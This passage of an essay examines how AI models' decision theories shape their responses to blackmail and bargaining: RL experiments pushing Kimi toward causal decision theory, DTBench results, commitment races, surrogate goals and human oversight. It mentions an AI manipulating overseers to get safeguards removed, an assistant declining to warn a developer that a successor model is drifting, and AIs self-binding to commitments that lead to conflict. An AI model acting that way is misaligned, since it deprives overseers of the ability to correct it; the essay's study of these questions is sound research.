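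Measuring H more carefully can't make up for this. In the late scenario, if H could be anywhere from 70% to 90%, the expected loss ranges from 7% to 9%. If T could be anywhere from 1% to 50%, which seems fair given how little anyone knows, the expected loss ranges from 0.8% to 40%.

A good record in ordinary use wouldn't narrow the range much either. Casper (2020) argues in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* that even a superintelligent system could have a stable weakness that leads to obviously bad decisions in a few unusual situations and rarely does any harm elsewhere. One of his examples is CDT's trouble with predictors. An AI could trade successfully for years without meeting anyone who had both its original code and a reason to use it.

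Casper also thinks that some weaknesses of this kind could help people contain an advanced AI. If an AI turned out to be misaligned, a large exposure left by its incomplete self-repair might therefore be useful to people who had archived its original weights.

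## Would AI systems correct the flaw when they design their successors?

People who archive an AI's original weights have leverage over it only as long as it, or whatever replaces it, would still give in to them. In the blackmail stories, the agent settles whether it will give in by editing its decision rule. A language model has no such rule to edit, because its response depends on billions of weights that nobody can adjust by hand with much precision. The closest it comes to rewriting itself is helping to train the next model.

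AI systems already do a lot of the work of developing their successors. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, reports that Anthropic merged eight times as many lines of code in 2026 as in 2024. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), METR, an independent evaluator, estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help with the research. But people still decide what each new model should be like, and in September Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 rated the model well below the company's human researchers and engineers.

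### Training instead of writing

Those people also choose most of what goes into the model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Claude Fable 5, the company trained it on public and private data and on text generated by other models, then trained it further to follow a written constitution. An older model can therefore influence a newer one through the text it generates or the training code it writes. Demski also mentions that an AI might get its safeguards removed less directly, by manipulating the humans in charge.

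The argument about CDT applies only to the extent that whoever makes these choices judges successors by their causal effects. Human developers who favoured LDT could train for it, even if a CDT model wrote some of the code. But an AI that reasoned causally and ran the whole process would aim for a successor that refuses threateners who study the new weights and gives in to those who work from the old ones. Such a successor would be hard to produce through training.

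One difficulty is that training changes the weights in many small steps, not at a single moment like 7am, and developers save snapshots along the way. A thief who stole a snapshot from halfway through would have a model that already contained part of the change.

The exception for old weights would also be hard to teach. The designer would need training examples in which threats differ only in which weights the threatener had studied, and real threateners may not reveal that. Suppose the successor can't learn the distinction and has to treat all threats alike. The designer expects *A* threats from people with the old weights, whatever the successor does, and *B* more from people who will study the new weights and threaten only a model that pays. If each threat costs $100 million to pay and $150 million to refuse, a successor that always pays loses 100*A* + 100*B* million dollars, and one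 that always refuses loses 150*A* million. Refusing is better if *B* is more than half of *A*.

So a CDT designer with only crude control over its successor might well train it to refuse everyone, including people who have the old weights. If those people could foresee this, they would have no reason to make threats. With better control over training, the designer could make the successor give in to them again.

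The designer might do this by writing the exception down, much as Anthropic writes a constitution, and training the successor to follow the text. Nobody seems to have tested whether this training would preserve a rule with a date in it.

### What reinforcement learning rewards

Developers also use reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. The algorithm compares attempts in much the same way as a CDT agent compares acts, even if nobody involved has a view about decision theory.

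*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas*, an experiment from August 2026, discusses a version of Newcomb's problem that shows why. Let *p* be the model's current probability of taking one box, and suppose the predictor knows *p*. The model scores 10*p* if it takes both boxes and 10*p* − 1 if it takes one. All the attempts in a batch come from the same weights and so share the same *p*, which means those that take both boxes score 1 more. Training therefore lowers *p*. A model that always took one box would score 9, but the trained model's score ends up near 0.

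A CDT agent with some foresight would see *p* falling and want to prevent it. The algorithm doesn't look ahead, so it produces something closer to plain CDT than to Son-of-CDT.

In the experiment, Kimi K2.6, a model from Moonshot AI, played the Prisoner's Dilemma against another instance with the same weights and prompt. Mutual cooperation earned each player 1 and mutual defection 0, while a lone defector got 2 and its partner lost 1. Training graded each answer by the average payoff it would get against the other answers in its group. If 90% of the answers cooperate, a cooperating answer scores 0.8 and a defecting one scores 1.8, so training favours defection until almost none cooperate.

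This took 70 steps and also changed Kimi's opinions. When asked a thousand times for its favourite decision theory, it named CDT 3.4 times as often as before. On a set of questions about decision-theoretic attitudes, 24 answers switched from favouring EDT to favouring CDT, and only 2 switched the other way. The training prompts avoided terms such as "decision theory" and "cooperate", but Kimi recognised the game anyway. Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans found a similar effect in *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*. They trained a model to maximise its payoff in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against a cooperative opponent, and it became more selfish in unrelated tasks, such as dividing money with a stranger.

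Companies are unlikely to train their products on exact twin dilemmas, and any pressure towards CDT in more realistic settings may be much weaker. Developers can also choose training methods that work against CDT. If all the copies working on a task share one score, a copy doesn't benefit from sabotaging another. An algorithm that compares whole sets of weights by having each set play against itself could favour those that cooperate.

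Readers of the Kimi experiment disagreed about where such choices would lead. One argued that companies have a commercial reason to make their AIs work well together, but no commercial reason to go beyond Son-of-CDT, which would achieve that. Another replied that training for cooperation would more likely produce EDT or an updateless theory, because those are the main cooperative theories the model has already learned. The reply seems more plausible for a model that learns from examples, since few examples of cooperation would teach it to make an exception for forecasts made before a certain date. This is still a guess about how models generalise.

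### How today's models lean

In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a dataset of questions about Newcomb-like problems to test how well models understand decision theory and which theory they favour. More capable models were more favourable to EDT. The current version, DTBench, measured the change in Kimi. According to Epoch AI, it consists of 537 handcrafted multiple-choice questions, most written by Oesterheld. Of these, 407 have correct answers, and random guessing would score 40% on those. The other 130 ask about attitudes, such as whether to take one box in Newcomb's problem.

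The best models now make few mistakes on this material. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the 407 questions correctly. If such a model favoured CDT, it wouldn't be because it had failed to understand the alternatives.

The lean towards EDT has continued. Across all the models it tested, DTBench found a correlation of about 0.8 between understanding decision theory and favouring EDT's answers. The correlation was 0.97 for Anthropic's models and 0.55 for OpenAI's. General ability still predicted a model's attitude to a scenario after accounting for how well the model understood that scenario. This counts against the explanation that all models are equally biased towards EDT and the better ones are merely more skilled at working out what it recommends.

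This doesn't show that intelligence leads to EDT, because release date predicted the preference as well as ability did among Anthropic's flagship models. Anything else that changed over the same period could be responsible. Newer models may have been trained on more text from LessWrong, a forum where most people favour one-boxing, or on more text from other models trained on it. *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder*, an informal check from early 2026, suggests that human raters may also have contributed.

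In that check, leading models took one box in Newcomb's problem and smoked in the smoking lesion case. An LDT agent does both, whereas the simplest form of EDT chooses not to smoke. When the Kimi experimenters asked other models for their favourite theory, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each named functional decision theory 100 times out of 100.

The difference between EDT and LDT matters for blackmail because an EDT agent pays once it knows the virus is live and an LDT agent doesn't. DTBench mostly can't distinguish the two. Cooper reviewed 17 questions on which Claude Opus 4.7 didn't fully agree with EDT and found only two where ordinary EDT differed from both its updateless version and functional decision theory. A high EDT score is therefore weak evidence about whether a model would give in to a live threat.

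Cooper discusses one question about building another AI. Alice is programming an AI agent, and her AI assistant notices that the training will make the agent behave more like a causal decision-maker than an evidential one. The question is whether the assistant must warn her. Opus 4.7 answered "No" all four times. DTBench scores this as the CDT answer, but Cooper points out that the question is obviously about other things too, such as what an assistant is obliged to mention. The result is therefore weak evidence about the model's decision theory, but better evidence that a model can favour EDT on most questions without treating it as a duty to tell a developer that a successor is drifting towards CDT.

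What models do in games varies more than what they say. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, had nine models play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma after telling them how similar the other player was, on a scale from 0% to 100%. Without any mention of similarity, every model except the old GPT-4o defected essentially every time. With it, six models went from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at 100%, and reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a similarity of 80%, but not at all at 100%. (Each figure comes from only ten samples.)

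The models' written reasoning explains the switch. Some treated the similarity score, *b*, as the probability that the other player would make the same choice, and usually assumed that the other player would otherwise defect. If mutual cooperation yields 2, mutual defection 1 and cooperating alone 0, then the expected value of cooperating is 2*b* and that of defecting is 1, so the model should cooperate when *b* is above one half. A CDT agent would defect at any value of *b*. GPT 5.4 mini's reasoning tended to follow CDT in treating the other player as beyond its control.

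Few of these leanings look settled. Kundu and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to similarity scores that were random noise, and that some models cooperated less when the prompt described the same measure as a difference. In another informal test, Fable 5 took both boxes by default but one box when told to ignore philosophers' consensus. After its training, Kimi said in 18 of 20 trials that cooperating with a twin was irrational, but when asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in that dilemma, it always said no.

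One reader of the Kimi results objected that a model has no single preference, because it can play characters who hold any of these theories. Someone who brings up functional decision theory probably favors it, so the model may just be telling users what they want to hear. If so, a model's answers in conversation are a poor guide to what it would build into a successor when there was no user to please.

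### Would reflection lead to one theory?

Eli Tyre asked why an AI's first decision theory should matter much. The early Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, imagined a "seed AI" that would improve itself into a superintelligence. Most of its parts would be flawed at first, and it would find and fix the flaws. Tyre wondered why it wouldn't also fix its decision theory, since it could notice, as the Institute's researchers had, that the theory made it exploitable.

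Yudkowsky replies that decision theory has more than one stopping point. CDT turns into Son-of-CDT, which approves of itself, rather than into functional decision theory. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, concludes more broadly that decision theories are probably more like values than beliefs about facts, so there is no reason to expect all sufficiently intelligent beings to end up with the same one. He suggests that people might build AIs that avoid acting on theories humans could reject after reflection, and that help humans work out which theory they endorse. He has no opinion on whether this would work better for decision theories than for values.

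Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, found this very hard to believe. He asked whether Shlegeris really thought that greater intelligence in no sense makes an agent cooperate with its copies. Shlegeris holds that a CDT agent would rewrite itself to cooperate with a twin, but that the result would still differ from an EDT agent's successor.

Habryka agreed that convergence wouldn't be complete, and compared it to learning from evidence. People who start with different probabilities tend to come to agree, but someone who assigns a possibility zero probability will never come to believe it. He expects decision theories to form classes in a similar way, and guesses that all actual minds will fall into one of them, though he says nobody has studied this. He also doubts that values make a good contrast, because most minds have only a partial idea of what they want and need some theory of belief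 and decision to work out the rest.

Shlegeris's comparison closely fits the ideal CDT agent, which gives zero weight to every connection that isn't causal, and he seems right about agents like that. Language models are different because they were trained on arguments for all the main decision theories and can come to favor any of them in the right context. Habryka's hope is more reasonable for them, though it depends on whether they stay this open as training continues.

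Wei Dai would prefer that an AI not use its current decision theory to settle the matter, because any theory people come up with may have flaws that other agents can exploit. He would have the AI put its superhuman effort first into philosophy, including the search for better decision theories, and only then into following one. He worries less about the AI choosing CDT or Son-of-CDT than about subtler mistakes. For example, it might spend too long simulating another agent, which would give that agent a reason to commit to accepting only a deal in its own favour. The AI might work out why the long simulation was unwise only after running it.

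Yudkowsky wrote in 2012 that he was sceptical of asking an AI to answer philosophical questions that its makers couldn't. Such questions are hard because nobody knows what procedure would give the right answer, so nobody can be confident that a given program carries out that procedure.

Dai's plan at least depends on a skill that people can partly measure. The Conceptual Reasoning Index combines DTBench's 407 questions with tests of consistency and of how closely models' ratings of philosophical arguments match those of human experts. In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6, against an estimated ceiling of about 91. Models scored near the top on DTBench but well short of it on judging arguments, the skill Dai's plan most requires. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues loosely expected that gap to start closing within about a year. A perfect score would mean only that a model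 agreed with the people who rated the arguments.

The Center on Long-Term Risk says that decision-theoretic attitudes "aren't self-correcting", and credits the point to work by Cooper and others. Retro blackmail is a possible example. An AI with a wrong belief about the stock market loses money it expected to make, and the surprise gives it a reason to reconsider. The CDT agent that declines the patch loses the $100 million it expected to lose, so the loss gives it no such reason.

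DiGiovanni makes a similar point with an imaginary conversation between two copies of an extremely capable AI that shares its makers' values. One defends its principles of reasoning by saying they work. The other replies that principles determine what counts as working. They decide to consult their developers' old opinions and idealise them, but can't agree on what "idealise" means. DiGiovanni concludes that the first AIs people rely on for such questions need suitable attitudes from the start, because those attitudes will shape the attitudes of their successors.

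The Center on Long-Term Risk asks how much later AIs' willingness to use cooperative bargaining methods might depend on the attitudes of earlier AIs and humans, even if nobody locks those attitudes in. A model that leaned towards CDT could unintentionally pass that leaning on through the text it generated for its successor.

So far, language models have moved in the opposite direction, apparently without their makers intending it, but 70 steps of training moved Kimi partway back. A reader of that experiment suggested telling the retrained Kimi what had happened to it, to see whether it would regard the training as an illegitimate influence and return to its earlier view. An ideal CDT agent wouldn't return, because it would judge the old view by its current standard. If Kimi did return, that would be some evidence that a model can correct a decision theory it acquired in training.

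## What could developers settle before an AI's first strategic encounters?

Developers can train a model to resist threats before anyone else has a copy to study, rather than wait to see whether it will correct its own decision theory. An AI's exposure to threats depends on what other agents knew about it before it changed, so an early change leaves them less information to exploit.

### Training refusal from the start

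Suppose a company finishes training a model to refuse blackmail before the weights leave its servers. Anyone who later steals the weights gets a copy that refuses. The researcher in retro blackmail would have no use for such a copy, and nobody would need to offer the model a patch it had an incentive to turn down.

Companies usually teach a model how to behave after it has learned from a large body of text, so they have snapshots from before that training. A thief who stole one would predict that the model will refuse to give in to a threat only if they knew about the later training. Developers could start earlier by including material about resisting threats in the first body of text. Anthropic tried something related in a study of why Claude 4 had resorted to blackmail in a test scenario. It trained models on synthetic documents, including fictional stories, imitations of ordinary training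 text and discussions of who Claude is. Anthropic considers this more effective than chat-style training for changing what a model has already learned about the world. But the study was about making threats, and a model could learn never to blackmail anyone while still giving in to blackmail.

However early the company acts, someone may have older information, like the researcher who studied the programmers instead of their code. Suppose a threatener with such information concluded, two years before the model existed, that the developers would build an AI that pays, and set up an irrevocable threat against it. By the time the developers train the model, they can't change that forecast. If they follow CDT strictly, they will want a model that pays this threatener but refuses threateners who study its weights. There is still a cutoff, but it now falls at the developers' decision instead of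 the model's later rewrite.

But older information is usually less useful. The researcher with the virus stood to gain only if the chance of payment was above 60%. Running stolen weights a thousand times could justify that much confidence, but interviewing people who haven't decided anything yet probably couldn't. Developers can also influence early forecasts by announcing, before they train a model, that it will refuse to pay.

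Developers can also train the AI to refuse all threats, with no exception for those based on old forecasts. With the usual sums, this is again worthwhile if it prevents more than one threat for every two it fails to prevent.

### Committing too soon

A policy that developers fix early can only reflect what they understood at the time. In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo argues that agents that care only about consequences rush to commit because they are both bullies and cowards. They make threats when they expect the victim to give in, and they give in to credible threats themselves. In the game of Chicken, the first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins, but if both do it at once, they crash.

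"First" here refers to the order in which agents learn things, which can differ from the order in which events happen. In a game of chicken, a driver who throws out the steering wheel gains nothing if the other driver commits without seeing it.

Kokotajlo gives the example of two AIs that think about game theory for a while and then rewrite themselves to resist bullying and punish it heavily. One counts any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution would give as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution instead. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have got.

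Suppose the two AIs meet years later and have to divide 100 units of computing power, of which the second AI can use at most 50. If they can't agree, neither gets anything. The Nash solution gives them 50 units each, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first AI about 67 and the second about 33. If the first AI uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and the second uses Nash, the first asks for about 67 units and the second for 50. Both meant only to defend themselves, but each demand counts as bullying under the other AI's definition, so they go to war.

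In the Center on Long-Term Risk's example, two AIs each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource before seeing what the other has done. Faster verification could help them avoid these incompatible demands, but it wouldn't help Kokotajlo's AIs, which adopted their definitions years before they met.

One objection is that a clever AI would foresee such a clash and make a better commitment. Kokotajlo answers that agents gain an advantage by committing early, which pushes them to act before they have thought enough, even though they would all benefit from thinking longer. Another objection is that costly fights are fairly rare among people. He replies that an AI can bind itself far more firmly than a person can, by altering its code. As a toddler, a friend of his used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but fortunately she had no way to commit herself to doing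 it. Kokotajlo isn't certain that the problem is a big one, but he thinks it deserves much more attention than it had received.

A disposition to refuse blackmail is less dangerous than a resolve to punish, but it also requires a definition of blackmail. Under a crude definition, a supplier who will stop deliveries unless the AI pays its bill would count as a blackmailer, and an AI that refused every such demand would soon lose its suppliers.

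### Giving threateners a harmless target

A *surrogate goal* is an extra goal that developers give an AI so that others will threaten that goal instead of something its owner cares about. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* gives an example in which Bob has handed some decisions to an AI agent. Alice threatens to spend $100 on adverts attacking his business. Bob tells his agent to care about Alice burning $100 of her own money exactly as much as it cares about the adverts. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success as if she threatened to run the adverts. If the agent refuses and she burns the money, Bob loses nothing.

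Suppose Alice demands $400, the adverts would cost Bob $1,000, and his agent gives in 70% of the time:

| | Alice threatens to run adverts | Alice threatens to burn $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's average gain | 0.7 × $400 − 0.3 × $100 = $250 | 0.7 × $400 − 0.3 × $100 = $250 |
| Bob's average loss | 0.7 × $400 + 0.3 × $1,000 = $580 | 0.7 × $400 = $280 |

Alice has no reason to prefer either threat, so Bob might let her burn only $90 for the same effect. That would raise her average gain to $253, and she would switch.

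The surrogate goal spares Bob the damage when a threat fails, but he still pays when one succeeds. If his agent always gave in, as a CDT agent does when paying is less bad than the harm, he would lose $400 with or without the surrogate goal. The goal also works only if Alice believes the agent has it. If she knows only the original code, she will still threaten to run the adverts.

But unlike the patch in retro blackmail, a surrogate goal doesn't change how the agent responds to ordinary threats, so the agent loses nothing against a threatener who has the old code. A CDT agent has no reason to resist it on that account. Alice has no reason to object either, whereas a policy of never giving in would cost her $250. The goal needs careful wording, because more people can burn $100 than can run a damaging advertising campaign, and Bob doesn't want to invite threats from all of them.

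The Center on Long-Term Risk says surrogate goals arguably work only if an agent adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitment. Suppose Bob knows he is about to install the goal, and first orders his agent to give in only 10% of the time. He can be stubborn because burnt money won't hurt him. Alice can see this, so she has reason to ignore the surrogate goal and go back to threatening him with adverts. If Bob instead installs the goal first and lets the agent decide how stubborn to be, the agent already minds the burning, so it doesn't have that reason to be more stubborn.

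### Making conflict cheaper for both sides

Surrogate goals are one kind of *safe Pareto improvement*, a change in how agents bargain that leaves them all better off whatever strategies they would otherwise have used. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) constructs another for a version of Chicken in which the second player can also concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second 0. Swerving is always better for the second player than conceding, so nobody expects a concession. Before the game, the players agree to play a symbolic version on paper and let the result determine what they really do.

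| Result on paper | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the first player dares on paper and the second swerves, the second really concedes and the first hands over 3 of the 8. If both dare on paper, a lottery gives them a 5 in 12 chance of a real collision, and otherwise both swerve.

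Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. This change of scale doesn't affect which strategies are better, so Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that the players will dare as often as in the original game. The players don't have to agree on who would have won. In experiments with randomly generated games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that allowing payments between the players made such improvements substantially more common.

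The Center on Long-Term Risk also describes *renegotiation programs*. Each of two AIs keeps its original demand but commits to accepting a less destructive outcome if the demands clash and the other AI has made a matching offer. In its example, one AI demands 50% and the other 80%, and without renegotiation the second would set off a doomsday device. With renegotiation, both still try to take over, but the second doesn't use the device. The two AIs that each demanded 60% could limit their losses in the same way. One danger is that an AI may demand more if it expects conflict to do less damage, and others may then refuse to take part.

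All these agreements need the other side's cooperation beforehand. They do nothing about a threatener who has already acted on the original code.

### Waiting, looking away and asking people

A compulsory delay would also help the two AIs that each demanded 60%. A shared registry could record when each AI announced its demand and keep either demand from becoming binding until an hour had passed. The AI that registered second would see the clash and could withdraw its demand if the first AI kept its own. But the registry works only if AIs can't easily bind themselves outside it. It also rewards whoever registers first, so AIs would still race.

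*Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) discusses a gradual approach, modelled on nuclear disarmament, for high-stakes encounters that will happen only once. The players take turns giving up options, and each checks that the other has done so before going further. AI systems might do this by alternately adding lines of code that rule out certain strategies. A workable sequence of steps is not guaranteed to exist in every game, and finding out whether one does can be computationally very hard.

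An AI can also make a partial commitment. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, DiGiovanni suggests that an AI might, for example, hand its future bargaining to a successor with a surrogate goal and settle its actual demands after it has learned more.

DiGiovanni also explains why an agent might choose not to learn what another agent has committed to. If Bob expects Alice to see his commitment and yield, he has a reason to commit to a high demand. Alice can remove that reason by showing him that she has cut off her means of finding out. Developers could do something similar for a causal AI by restricting what it thinks about, as in Yudkowsky's proposal for a limited AI that considers only things near it. But Bob may cut off his means of finding out too, and then both would commit without knowing what the other has done. Ignorance also doesn't protect against a virus that is already running,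 and an AI that can't think about threateners can't help its owner prepare for them.

Developers could instead leave all such commitments to human overseers, who can judge each case individually and are harder to simulate than a program. But a threatener would then try to predict the overseers' decisions, perhaps from decades of records about them. The overseers may also respond too slowly, since the virus in the blackmail stories leaves only a day to respond.

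The Center on Long-Term Risk describes a more extreme failure. Developers forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, and then a war between AIs wipes out humanity, so nobody is left to approve a surrogate goal. The Center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't possibly consult a human, and expects this to add very little risk of misalignment. But the exception relies on the AI to judge correctly that nobody is available.

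| Option | How it would reduce losses | When it has to be in place | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the AI to refuse | Threats stop being profitable | Before others copy the AI or forecast its behaviour | Full damage from threats that come anyway |
| Surrogate goal | Failed threats do no harm | Arguably before any other bargaining commitment | Successful threats cost as much as before |
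| Symbolic games and renegotiation | Conflict costs both sides less | Before the encounter | The other side has to take part |
| Delayed commitments | Agents can notice a clash and withdraw | Before anyone commits | Agents may commit elsewhere |
| Restricting what the AI thinks about | Commitments meant to influence it lose their purpose | Before it learns of them | A less useful AI, and blind clashes |
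| Human overseers | People judge each case | Before the AI can bind itself | Slow, and people may be out of reach |

Developers could combine refusal with a surrogate goal, so that some of the threats made anyway would do no harm. They would have to install the surrogate goal before deciding how often the AI should refuse, for the same reason Bob did.

### Dispositions in current language models

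*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* tests four ways to give a language model a surrogate goal, using 101 stories about threats. The models were old ones, such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3. In early trials, some seemed never to give in to threats, so the researchers rewrote the prompt to get more varied behaviour. Even strong models often gave in as readily to pointless threats, such as one to spend money on baking pineapple pizzas, as to real ones.

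The simplest of the four methods was a prompt that explained the goal. The second trained the model on examples. The third used three separate prompts: one to detect a threat to burn money, one to translate it into the ordinary threat it replaced, and one that responded to the translation and didn't mention the surrogate goal. The fourth added special training for the translation step. The last three methods made the models respond to both kinds of threat in nearly the same way, and the simple prompt did much worse.

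The researchers also checked whether models now tried to save money from burning when nobody was making a threat. The three-prompt method had fewer side effects, changing the models' behaviour by roughly 1–5% across 1,216 such stories, compared with about 9% for training on examples. But the three-prompt method's instructions sit outside the weights, where an owner could quietly remove them, so a rival might find a trained-in goal easier to believe.

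Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, tested newer models against one another. When AI reviewers rejected a request after a threat, they usually named the coercion and said it had no bearing on their decision. Threats worked better in negotiations over a meeting time, where agents told to use them got the time they wanted in 53.5% of runs, compared with 2.7% for agents told to negotiate fairly. However, 44.7% of the runs with threats ended with no meeting, mostly when the other agent was Claude Sonnet 4.6. That model tended to offer a compromise, and the threatening agent tended to hold out for more.

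In these tests, the threatening agents made threats because the researchers told them to. The results therefore show how models respond to threats, but not whether a reputation for refusing would have prevented them.

Developers could make such a reputation easier to acquire through the documents they publish about how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic generally prefers cultivating good judgement to using rules and decision procedures. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude's Constitutional Structure*, notes that the constitution does not explicitly discuss functional decision theory, which would favour refusing.

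DiGiovanni suggests that an AI could partly commit itself by putting strong norms of impartial bargaining into a specification that others can audit. A rival could check a model's behaviour more easily against a definite rule about threats than against a general appeal to judgement, though a model using judgement would handle the supplier's unpaid bill better. If a company published such a rule before training began, and had a record of training its models to follow its published rules, even a forecaster who had studied only the developers would have reason to expect the model to refuse a threat.
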